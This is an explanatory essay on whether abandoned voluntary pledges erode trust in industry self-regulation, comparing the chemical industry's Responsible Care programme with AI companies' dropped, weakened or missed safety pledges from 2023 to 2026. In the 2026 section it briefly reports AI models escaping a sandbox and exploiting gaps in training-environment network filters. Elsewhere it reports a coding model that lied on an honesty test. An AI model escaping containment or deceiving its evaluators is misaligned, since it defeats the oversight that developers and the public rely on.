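# How abandoned voluntary pledges change trust in industry self-regulation of AI

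## Voluntary programmes and the ways companies abandon them

In industry self-regulation, companies write, monitor and enforce the rules for their own conduct. It usually relies on voluntary pledges, which are public promises to do more than the law requires. Companies that share a set of pledges form a voluntary programme, usually run by a trade association, a non-profit body or a government. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have made many such pledges since 2023, and several companies have since dropped, weakened or missed some of them. Other industries were the first to face the question of whether such retreats make the public and officials less willing to let an industry govern itself.

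Much of the evidence comes from the chemical industry, whose voluntary programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in the 1980s. More than 60 national associations now run a version of it, according to *40 years of the global responsible care framework*, a page from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body.

### Why an industry regulates itself

A chemical plant that leaks gas harms people who neither own it nor buy from it. If the company does not pay for that harm, it has too little reason to prevent it, which is the usual argument for a law. But the leak also hurts the company's competitors by damaging the industry's reputation. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while those further away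 judged it by the image of the whole industry, so good conduct at Dow's own plants did little for its reputation in most of the country.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats an industry's shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery, that every firm uses and any firm can spoil. Outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they punish the whole group. When the US government could not establish which firms had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the founding chairman of the nuclear operators' own safety institute called each operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

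Companies also regulate themselves to prevent new laws. Canadian chemical executives saw regulations increase in the United States while their own government was rewriting its statute on environmental contaminants. The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, stated this aim in its *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990), which lists "a slowing in public desire for regulation" among the results the association hoped to measure.

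Industries seem to adopt environmental codes more because of a bad reputation than because of danger alone. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* found such codes at only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, mostly in industries that the public thought careless or unsafe. Drug makers also sell chemicals, and side effects kill many of their customers, but they had a better reputation and no plans for a code.

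The same motives give each member a reason to cheat, because a better reputation for the industry helps every company in it, including those that spent nothing on safety. A trade association has limited means to stop this. It depends on members' dues, and a member under pressure can quit. Antitrust law also often forbids it to control what its members do.

### Bhopal, Institute and the founding of Responsible Care

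In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as the standard of care after an accident.

On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic pesticide ingredient, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The National Research Council's *Bhopal and Chemical Process Safety* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800 and cites estimates that up to 200,000 people suffered serious illness, disability or early death. The board of the Canadian chemical industry association voted unanimously at a special meeting to make the Responsible Care commitment a condition of membership. By then 96 per cent of members had already signed, according to the Chemistry Industry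 Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, so the vote mainly removed the option of backing out.

Union Carbide also made MIC at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. It halted production there for several months and spent about $5 million on safety equipment. According to Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, it also declared that a disaster like Bhopal could not happen at Institute. On 11 August 1985 a cloud of other chemicals, including the pesticide ingredient aldicarb oxime, drifted out of the plant. The National Research Council's *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that 136 people were sent to hospitals and nobody died. The plant's doctor told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant. Within two days the national press was reporting that the company had placed it in the most toxic of four categories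 in a memo to Congress the year before. The leak did far less physical harm than Bhopal, but Coppock judges that it badly damaged the company's credibility because it came so soon after the assurance.

In 1986, Congress responded to both accidents with a law that made plants disclose their hazardous chemicals, so the American industry was already subject to a new statute when it took up the Canadian idea. The Public Perception Committee proposed the programme, and the board approved it unanimously on 13 September 1988. According to the minutes (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988), each company would sign ten guiding principles, tell its employees about them and instruct its managers to make "good faith efforts" to follow codes of practice. The codes would set objectives but no numerical standards, and companies would evaluate themselves. The board could remove a member only "in an extreme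 case", after talks had failed.

One of the ten principles committed members to help government create responsible laws. The day before the vote, the chairman had welcomed the failure of a clean-air bill and counted it among the association's major achievements of the summer. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later added the third-party audits that appear in its *Responsible Care Overview*.

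### How companies defect

The clearest way for a company to abandon a programme is to leave it. The Canadian association asked one member to leave because it was not doing the required public outreach, and another left after a disagreement over advertising. But outsiders learn of an exit only if somebody announces it. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, an American body with a code modelled on Responsible Care, ended nine memberships after 1998 when companies refused an on-site audit. Nash reports that the association announced this publicly but would not name the companies.

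A company can also delete a pledge, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons. Anyone with a copy of the old text can prove a deletion. It is harder to prove that a company has weakened a pledge, for example by changing "we will halve our emissions by 2000" to "we aim to reduce our emissions". The wording is public, but readers have to compare the two versions and decide whether the difference matters, and the company can call the change a clarification.

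Missed deadlines are easy to see when both the date and the result are public. The chemical distributors required a first self-assessment by 1 July 1992, and their board suspended several companies that failed to deliver one. All of them later complied and rejoined. The American version of Responsible Care set no deadline for full implementation until 1996, when the board chose the end of 1999, so before then no company could be late in fully implementing it.

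Abandonment is hardest to see when a company remains a signatory but does not do what it pledged. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998) describes an attempt to detect such companies by telephone. Staff and volunteers of the Public Interest Research Groups, a network of campaign organisations, called 187 plants in 25 states and asked seven basic questions. All the plants belonged to companies that had pledged to be open about their chemicals. Only 42 plants, or 22 per cent, answered all seven questions, and at 72 plants the callers never reached anyone who could respond. The network was lobbying for stricter disclosure laws and chose the plants with the largest toxic releases in each state, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole industry. The survey does give an idea of how much work it takes an outsider to detect this kind of abandonment.

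Members' failures sometimes come to light in court. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member of the Canadian programme, received the largest penalty ever imposed under federal environmental law. Associations often know more than they publish. In 2000 the American association decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking only with them.

Associations have a reason to be discreet about violators. Keeping a violator damages the programme's credibility, but expelling it means losing influence over a company whose next accident will hurt everyone. Canadian officials of the programme acknowledged this dilemma to Moffet and colleagues. Any list of known defections will therefore include too few cases of quiet non-compliance relative to deletions and missed dates.

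### Four things called trust

"Trust in the industry" may refer to confidence in one company, confidence in the industry as a whole, belief that self-regulation works, or support for a law. People can change their minds about some of these and not the others. Suppose a resident of Institute, West Virginia, already wanted stricter chemical laws in 1984. The leak of 1985 might destroy her confidence in Union Carbide, then in chemical companies generally, then in the idea that they can police themselves, but she would still give a pollster the same answer about a law. Support for a law can also stay the same across a whole population when most people already favour regulation, or when they think no better of the government than of the companies.

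The Public Agenda Foundation, a non-partisan research body, ran focus groups in the same valley in the weeks after the leak and a wider survey that autumn. Coppock reports that residents felt goodwill towards the chemical companies but questioned their commitment to reducing health hazards and did not entirely trust what they said. Residents would accept some trade-offs for a stronger economy, though generally not weaker environmental rules. There was no matching survey from before the leak, so the results cannot show which attitudes had changed. They do show that people can feel goodwill towards an employer while doubting what it says and opposing weaker environmental rules.

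National polls from the period measured dislike of the chemical industry separately from demand for regulation. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40 per cent in 1979 to 58 per cent in 1989, according to figures the Chemical Manufacturers Association presented to its board. The share who thought the industry was under-regulated rose less, from 57 per cent in 1980 to 68 per cent in 1988, and was already a majority in 1980.

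### Three audiences

Trust can also change differently from one group to another. The American association planned as early as 1979 to poll the general public separately from government and from "political actives", according to *Polling, PR and propaganda*, a page by the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation. During a Dow advertising campaign between 1986 and 1988, very positive ratings of the company rose by 21 per cent in federal agencies and by 8 per cent in Congress, while approval among interest groups fell by 1 per cent.

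There was a similar split in Canada after Responsible Care. Industry and government officials agreed that trust between them had grown. In a 1999 survey, the public still rated the industry no better than fair at minimising risks to health and the environment. Some environmental and labour advocates became more cynical because the association had begun to cite the programme as a reason not to regulate its members.

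Part of the explanation is probably how much each group knows. Most members of the public never encounter a voluntary programme; even among the American chemical industry's own employees, 35 per cent did not know in 1995 what Responsible Care was. Activists look for broken promises, as the 1998 telephone survey illustrates. Officials deal with companies directly and can respond with inspections or legislation when a company disappoints them, so a defection may still harm the company even if the public never hears about it.

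### Kinds of evidence

Survey experiments provide the clearest evidence about cause. Researchers randomly assign people to read either a news item, such as one about a dropped pledge, or a neutral text, then ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers too large to be luck must come from the item. But most people shown the item would have missed the news in ordinary life, and they usually answer within minutes of reading it.

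In an event study, the researcher estimates how a share price would have moved over a few days without the event, subtracts that from how it did move, and adds up the daily differences to get the cumulative abnormal return. Barnett and King applied this method to 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. A newspaper search found 359 possible accidents, and they could establish the basic facts of 123. They then dropped 15 accidents that injured nobody, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal, which they considered too extreme. After the remaining 92 accidents, the companies responsible lost on average about 1 per cent of their expected value within five days.

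A share price fall like this reflects how much investors think an accident will cost, for example through lost customers or new rules. Public anger affects the price only where it threatens profits. The method cannot cover privately held companies, and in this case it provides no direct evidence about the largest disaster of the period.

Repeated polls track real-world opinion over long periods, but they make it hard to separate the causes of a change. By October 1990, about half a year after the chemical industry announced Responsible Care to the public in the run-up to Earth Day, the share of Americans who thought the industry was under-regulated had reached 74 per cent. The programme may not have improved opinion, or the figure might have been even higher without it. The numbers also come from more than one pollster, and the committee that assembled them was asking members to pay for an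 advertising campaign.

Case histories such as Coppock's follow a single episode closely enough to show who said what, when, and what happened next. They are the main source on how officials react, since legislators rarely take part in experiments. But they lack a comparison. Congress passed the 1986 disclosure law after the accidents at both Bhopal and Institute, and LaPlante notes that 21 states already had such laws by 1985, so nobody can say how much Union Carbide's failed assurance contributed to the law's passage.

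## The AI safety pledges that were dropped, weakened or missed

The AI industry has a much shorter record of pledges than the chemical industry, and most of it is in public documents. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

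A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The table lists six pledges that companies later abandoned in whole or in part.

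| Pledge | Date made | Date and kind of defection | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: build no weapons, and no surveillance tools that violate international norms | June 2018 | February 2025, deleted | Global competition over AI, in which democracies should lead |
| OpenAI: spend 20 per cent of its computing power on controlling very capable AI | July 2023 | May 2024, reportedly missed; OpenAI disbanded the team | None for the shortfall; said it was spreading the work across its research |
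| Google: publish safety reports on significant new models | July 2023 | March 2025, late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | The release was experimental |
| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | September 2023 | February 2026, removed | A lone pause would let less careful rivals set the pace |
| OpenAI: release no model that it still rates above medium risk after adding safeguards | December 2023 | April 2025, weakened; it may now relax its rules if a rival releases a riskier system | A rival's release would change the overall risk |
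| xAI: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | May 2024 | February 2025, missed; it published only a draft | None |

### Missed deadlines and a deletion

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is the processing power of its chips) over four years to keeping AI much smarter than people under human control. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that same month that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to the promised 20 per cent.

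OpenAI did not publish figures that could confirm or refute this, so the claim that it broke its promise rests on what former employees told the press. The four-year period runs until July 2027, but it is hard to see how a team that no longer existed could have used its share. OpenAI did not replace the original figure with a new one.

In February 2025, Google removed the section of its AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. That section, which dated from 2018, included weapons and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google replaced it with a promise of human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A reader could have named a product that would break the old principles, such as a guided missile, but the new ones don't rule out any product by name.

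The following month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which summarizes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google said it considered the release experimental, although the public was already using it. The White House commitments required reports on significant new public releases but set no deadline, so Google could dispute that it had broken them. Critics said a safety report is most useful before people start to rely on the model.

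xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an actual date to meet. In February 2025 it posted a draft framework that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, and it promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date as well and published the finished framework in August 2025.

### Compliance with the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signatories that had quietly failed to comply. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

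The researchers then searched for evidence on all 16 signatories. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

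The companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company could score zero because it published too little evidence, even if it had acted on a commitment. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly do not build models. High scores can overstate the effect of the commitments, because companies earned credit for things they would have done without signing. OpenAI scored 83 per cent seven months after it disbanded its alignment team, because the score did not cover its 20 per cent promise, which was not part of the White House commitments.

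The study is therefore a better guide to how much outsiders can find out than to how much companies did, like the 1998 telephone survey of chemical plants. Wang and colleagues consider the difficulty of checking what companies did the main flaw in the programme's design. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done, and much of the pledges' wording was too vague to show what would count as keeping them.

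### Promises to pause

The pledges that would hurt a company's business most are those to stop training a model, or hold back its release, when safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's 2023 framework included such a pledge. In April 2025 the company added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

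Anthropic had made the most explicit promise. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the safeguards required for models that posed a given degree of danger. A model would reach level 3, for instance, if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic would then need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The opening of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

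Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that sentence. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That list now includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

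Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability has its own risks under control. It has not promised to delay when a less careful rival is close behind, which is the situation companies usually cite to explain why they cannot slow down.

Several new obligations replaced the old promise. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that judges how dangerous its models are overall and explains why it went ahead. It must also keep a public roadmap of safety goals and report whether it meets them, though it says these are not "hard commitments". Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The company did not lower its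 existing safeguards.

In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The main argument, in the policy itself, was that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

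Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that this was a U-turn. Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, found the timing suspicious because on the same day the US defense secretary had reportedly threatened to cut Anthropic off unless it loosened its limits on military use. However, that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the shared date is weak evidence that it was connected to the promise to pause.

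How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the promise had been. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy already had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The promise had become conditional 16 months before Anthropic dropped it, and six months before OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals. The condition was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct the many readers who thought the promise was firm.

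Anthropic (2026) lists other small changes in its public history of the policy. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it reported that ruling out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research was getting harder. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic explained each change, and some may have been sensible, but few people outside the field would have noticed any of them.

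The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger limits. Some had made the pledges depend on what competitors did. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

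For the index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Anthropic had received the same grade in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, so removing its promise to pause did not change its overall grade.

The institute campaigns on AI risk and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies supports the finding, but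 the institute's summary quotes no wording from Google DeepMind or Meta.

All four companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can weaken its framework and remain a signatory. In July, Anthropic (2026) still listed Seoul among its voluntary commitments and cited its revised policy as part of how it was meeting them.

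### Pauses and new pledges in 2026

OpenAI kept one of its more demanding promises in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. In hacking, this means that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. The company expanded its safety tests, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

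The slowdown soon extended beyond Astra. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the decision to the evidence on Astra and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It stated that Astra had played no part in that incident.

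OpenAI paused training again the following month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the network filters around its training environment on 20 September. Training and testing of the most capable models resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running during the pause, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI lost research time, but customers could not have known about the pause unless they followed the news.

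During the second pause, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for itself and other developers in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration.

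Anthropic has met some of the goals that replaced its promise to pause. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

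Anthropic has also accepted more outside scrutiny. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in the autumn to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had started by November.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if safety progress was not good enough by January. He still considered a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

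The announcement came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In April it had added a line to its policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Under the 2023 promise, an outsider could at least ask whether the company had reached a safety level without the matching safeguards. Now Anthropic decides both when to stop and when it has made enough progress to start again. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, but one day's movement without a comparison is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

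On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman addressed the problem of rivals by proposing that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan offered Anthropic's help but warned that companies could easily game a limit of this kind.

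## Four views of what an abandoned pledge does to trust

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Commentators mostly agreed about what the company had done but disagreed about how it would affect trust. Some expected it to discredit every AI company's promises, while others had never believed the promise. Some blamed the lack of any outside check. Anthropic's staff argued that a company should be able to correct a mistake in public. Researchers who study older industries have made similar arguments. The four positions overlap, and several people hold more than one.

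### Distrust spreads from one company to the rest

This argument assumes that all the firms in an industry share one reputation. Barnett and King build on the economist Jean Tirole's theory of collective reputation. When outsiders know little about the individual members of a group, they expect each member to behave as the group has in the past, so newcomers can suffer for an "original sin" committed before they joined. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that his firm had been doing fine until "we were painted with the same brush".

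Regulators often write one rule for a whole industry because it is easier to administer, so careful firms have to follow it too. Campaigners may choose their targets almost at random. Nike and Starbucks, for example, faced protests over suppliers whose working conditions were no worse than those of their rivals' suppliers. After a major scandal, people watch the industry more closely, so a minor failure they would once have ignored does more harm.

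Barnett and King argue that an accident matters partly because it can reveal that managers chose to spend too little on safety. A dropped pledge reveals a management decision more directly, so their reasoning carries over to AI fairly well. It may apply especially to Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who concluded that AI companies "are more alike than different". Axios reported that the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called the weakened promises to pause "moving the goalposts" and thought they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

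Psychologists offer a different reason to expect damage. They argue that people resent a broken promise more than the absence of one. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that someone who condemns a misdeed also signals that they behave well themselves, and listeners give them credit for it. If the speaker turns out to do the same thing, listeners feel that the speaker got that credit by deception.

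The researchers tested this in five studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 people read short stories about possible misdeeds, such as a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than directly denying it did.

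In the third study, every character did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some had condemned the behavior beforehand, some had falsely denied doing it, and some had said nothing. Participants rated the hypocrites lowest, the liars slightly higher and the silent characters highest. The gap between hypocrites and liars was about half as large as the gap between liars and silent characters, so most of the hypocrites' penalty came from having misled people at all.

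The fourth study included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. But in the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious misdeed did not help.

If people judge companies in this way, a company that promises to pause and then withdraws the promise should lose more trust than one that never promised anything. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

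The psychological account therefore differs from the theory of shared reputation on which companies lose trust. If outsiders cannot tell companies apart, they should trust all of them less. If they resent the false signal, most of the loss should fall on the company that sent it, and a rival that promised nothing might even look better by comparison. The experiments also differ from company pledges. They tested reactions to individuals who condemned other people's conduct, and participants knew for certain what each character had done, whereas a company makes a promise about its own future, and the public often has to work out whether it broke that promise.

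### Most people's trust hardly changes

Few people argue this view in full, but parts of it are easy to find. A dropped pledge cannot disappoint someone who never heard of it, and even many employees of the American chemical industry did not know what Responsible Care was. Some people who do hear may not mind. Malhotra (2019), a political scientist at Stanford, notes that recent evidence has challenged the idea that companies win over customers by going beyond the law. Some of that evidence suggests that consumers care about price and not much about corporate responsibility.

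People who follow an industry most closely may already expect it to break its promises. Barnett and King note that if outsiders understand how likely an error is, they learn nothing new when it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in Anthropic's policy. Another critic, I.M.J. McInnis, was not angry about the weaker policy because "that was priced in". Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the lost promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

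Support for stricter laws also can't rise much if most people already want them, as polls on the chemical industry suggested they did in the 1980s.

One weakness of the argument from low expectations is that people seem to learn less from failures in systems they think they understand. Barnett and King cite research suggesting that a train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, while a small incident at a nuclear waste site can cause a great deal because people take it as a warning of worse to come. AI is probably closer to the waste site.

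Low trust may also result from earlier broken promises. Yudkowsky could recall only one exception to the pattern of AI companies abandoning burdensome safety promises when the time came to keep them. If each broken promise makes the next less surprising, polls taken just before and after the latest one will show little change even though the series as a whole has greatly reduced trust. Not everyone had low expectations, however. The reader who complained that OpenAI was getting off lightly had believed the promise to pause and, after the change, stopped taking anything Anthropic said at face value.

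### Rules and outside checks decide the outcome

A company gives up almost nothing by signing a promise that nobody checks. Careful and careless companies therefore both sign, and outsiders learn little from the list of signatories. On this view, the first defection exposes a weakness that the pledge had from the start.

Barnett and King set out the conditions under which outsiders can learn something useful from a firm's membership of a programme. The rules must be demanding enough to keep poor performers out, but good performers must still benefit overall from joining. Somebody credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check that members comply. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, for example by choosing whose products to buy.

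If an auditor catches a violator and the programme expels it, the public has some reason to think that the remaining members passed the audit that the violator failed. If members only make promises, the same violation suggests that nobody was checking any of them.

Gallagher applies this reasoning to AI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. She argues that the problem comes from letting companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and that it would arise even if everyone involved meant well. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies "can and will" discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who finance the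 largest models would not tolerate safety rules that reduced their returns.

One of her examples is xAI, whose finished framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought OpenAI's framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. There was no independent body that could settle the disagreement before the release.

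Gallagher does not think audits alone would solve this. Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's AI safety law, and she expects an auditor would probably find the company in compliance because its commitments there are so easy to meet. She prefers the American accounting model, in which an expert non-profit body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. She acknowledges an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards and that California's law may be better for being flexible.

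The public may also not care much about how voluntary programmes are designed. Malhotra and two colleagues asked activists, officials and ordinary citizens about imaginary programmes, and found that the number of companies taking part mattered more to them than how much each company did. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and that it may be more important for outside bodies to check companies and tell the public what they find. A programme with weak rules could therefore keep its support for years if nobody exposes it, and audits might protect trust only if people hear about the results.

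### Companies should be able to revise a promise openly

The fullest defence of Anthropic's change came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023, later joined the company and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he gives his own opinions, not Anthropic's. He had hoped that voluntary policies would make companies work harder on safety and give governments rules to copy. He denies ever relying on them to bring about a long pause by one company.

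Karnofsky thinks he and others overestimated how much tests would reveal. He expects that companies will be unable to show whether the risk is low or high for a long time. A company that paused alone during that time would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

He says the old promise also distorted work inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next danger thresholds within two years. People generally took the policy to mean that the company would then have to keep out state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions almost as severe. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. He does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to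 lack relevant capabilities".

By contrast, he thinks the goal of making Anthropic's filters hard to bypass worked well because it was difficult but possible. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public target gave them a reason to. He expects the company's new goals to work the same way, because staff who miss them would face embarrassment and poor performance reviews, though he admits he cannot be sure.

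He would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had known that people would regard any later loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, even when it loosens a promise. He argues that if they punish every loosening, other companies will learn to promise only what they are sure they can do.

Anthropic gave a related reason in its official announcement. It had never fully defined its higher safety levels, so it could have technically kept the promise by defining them to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

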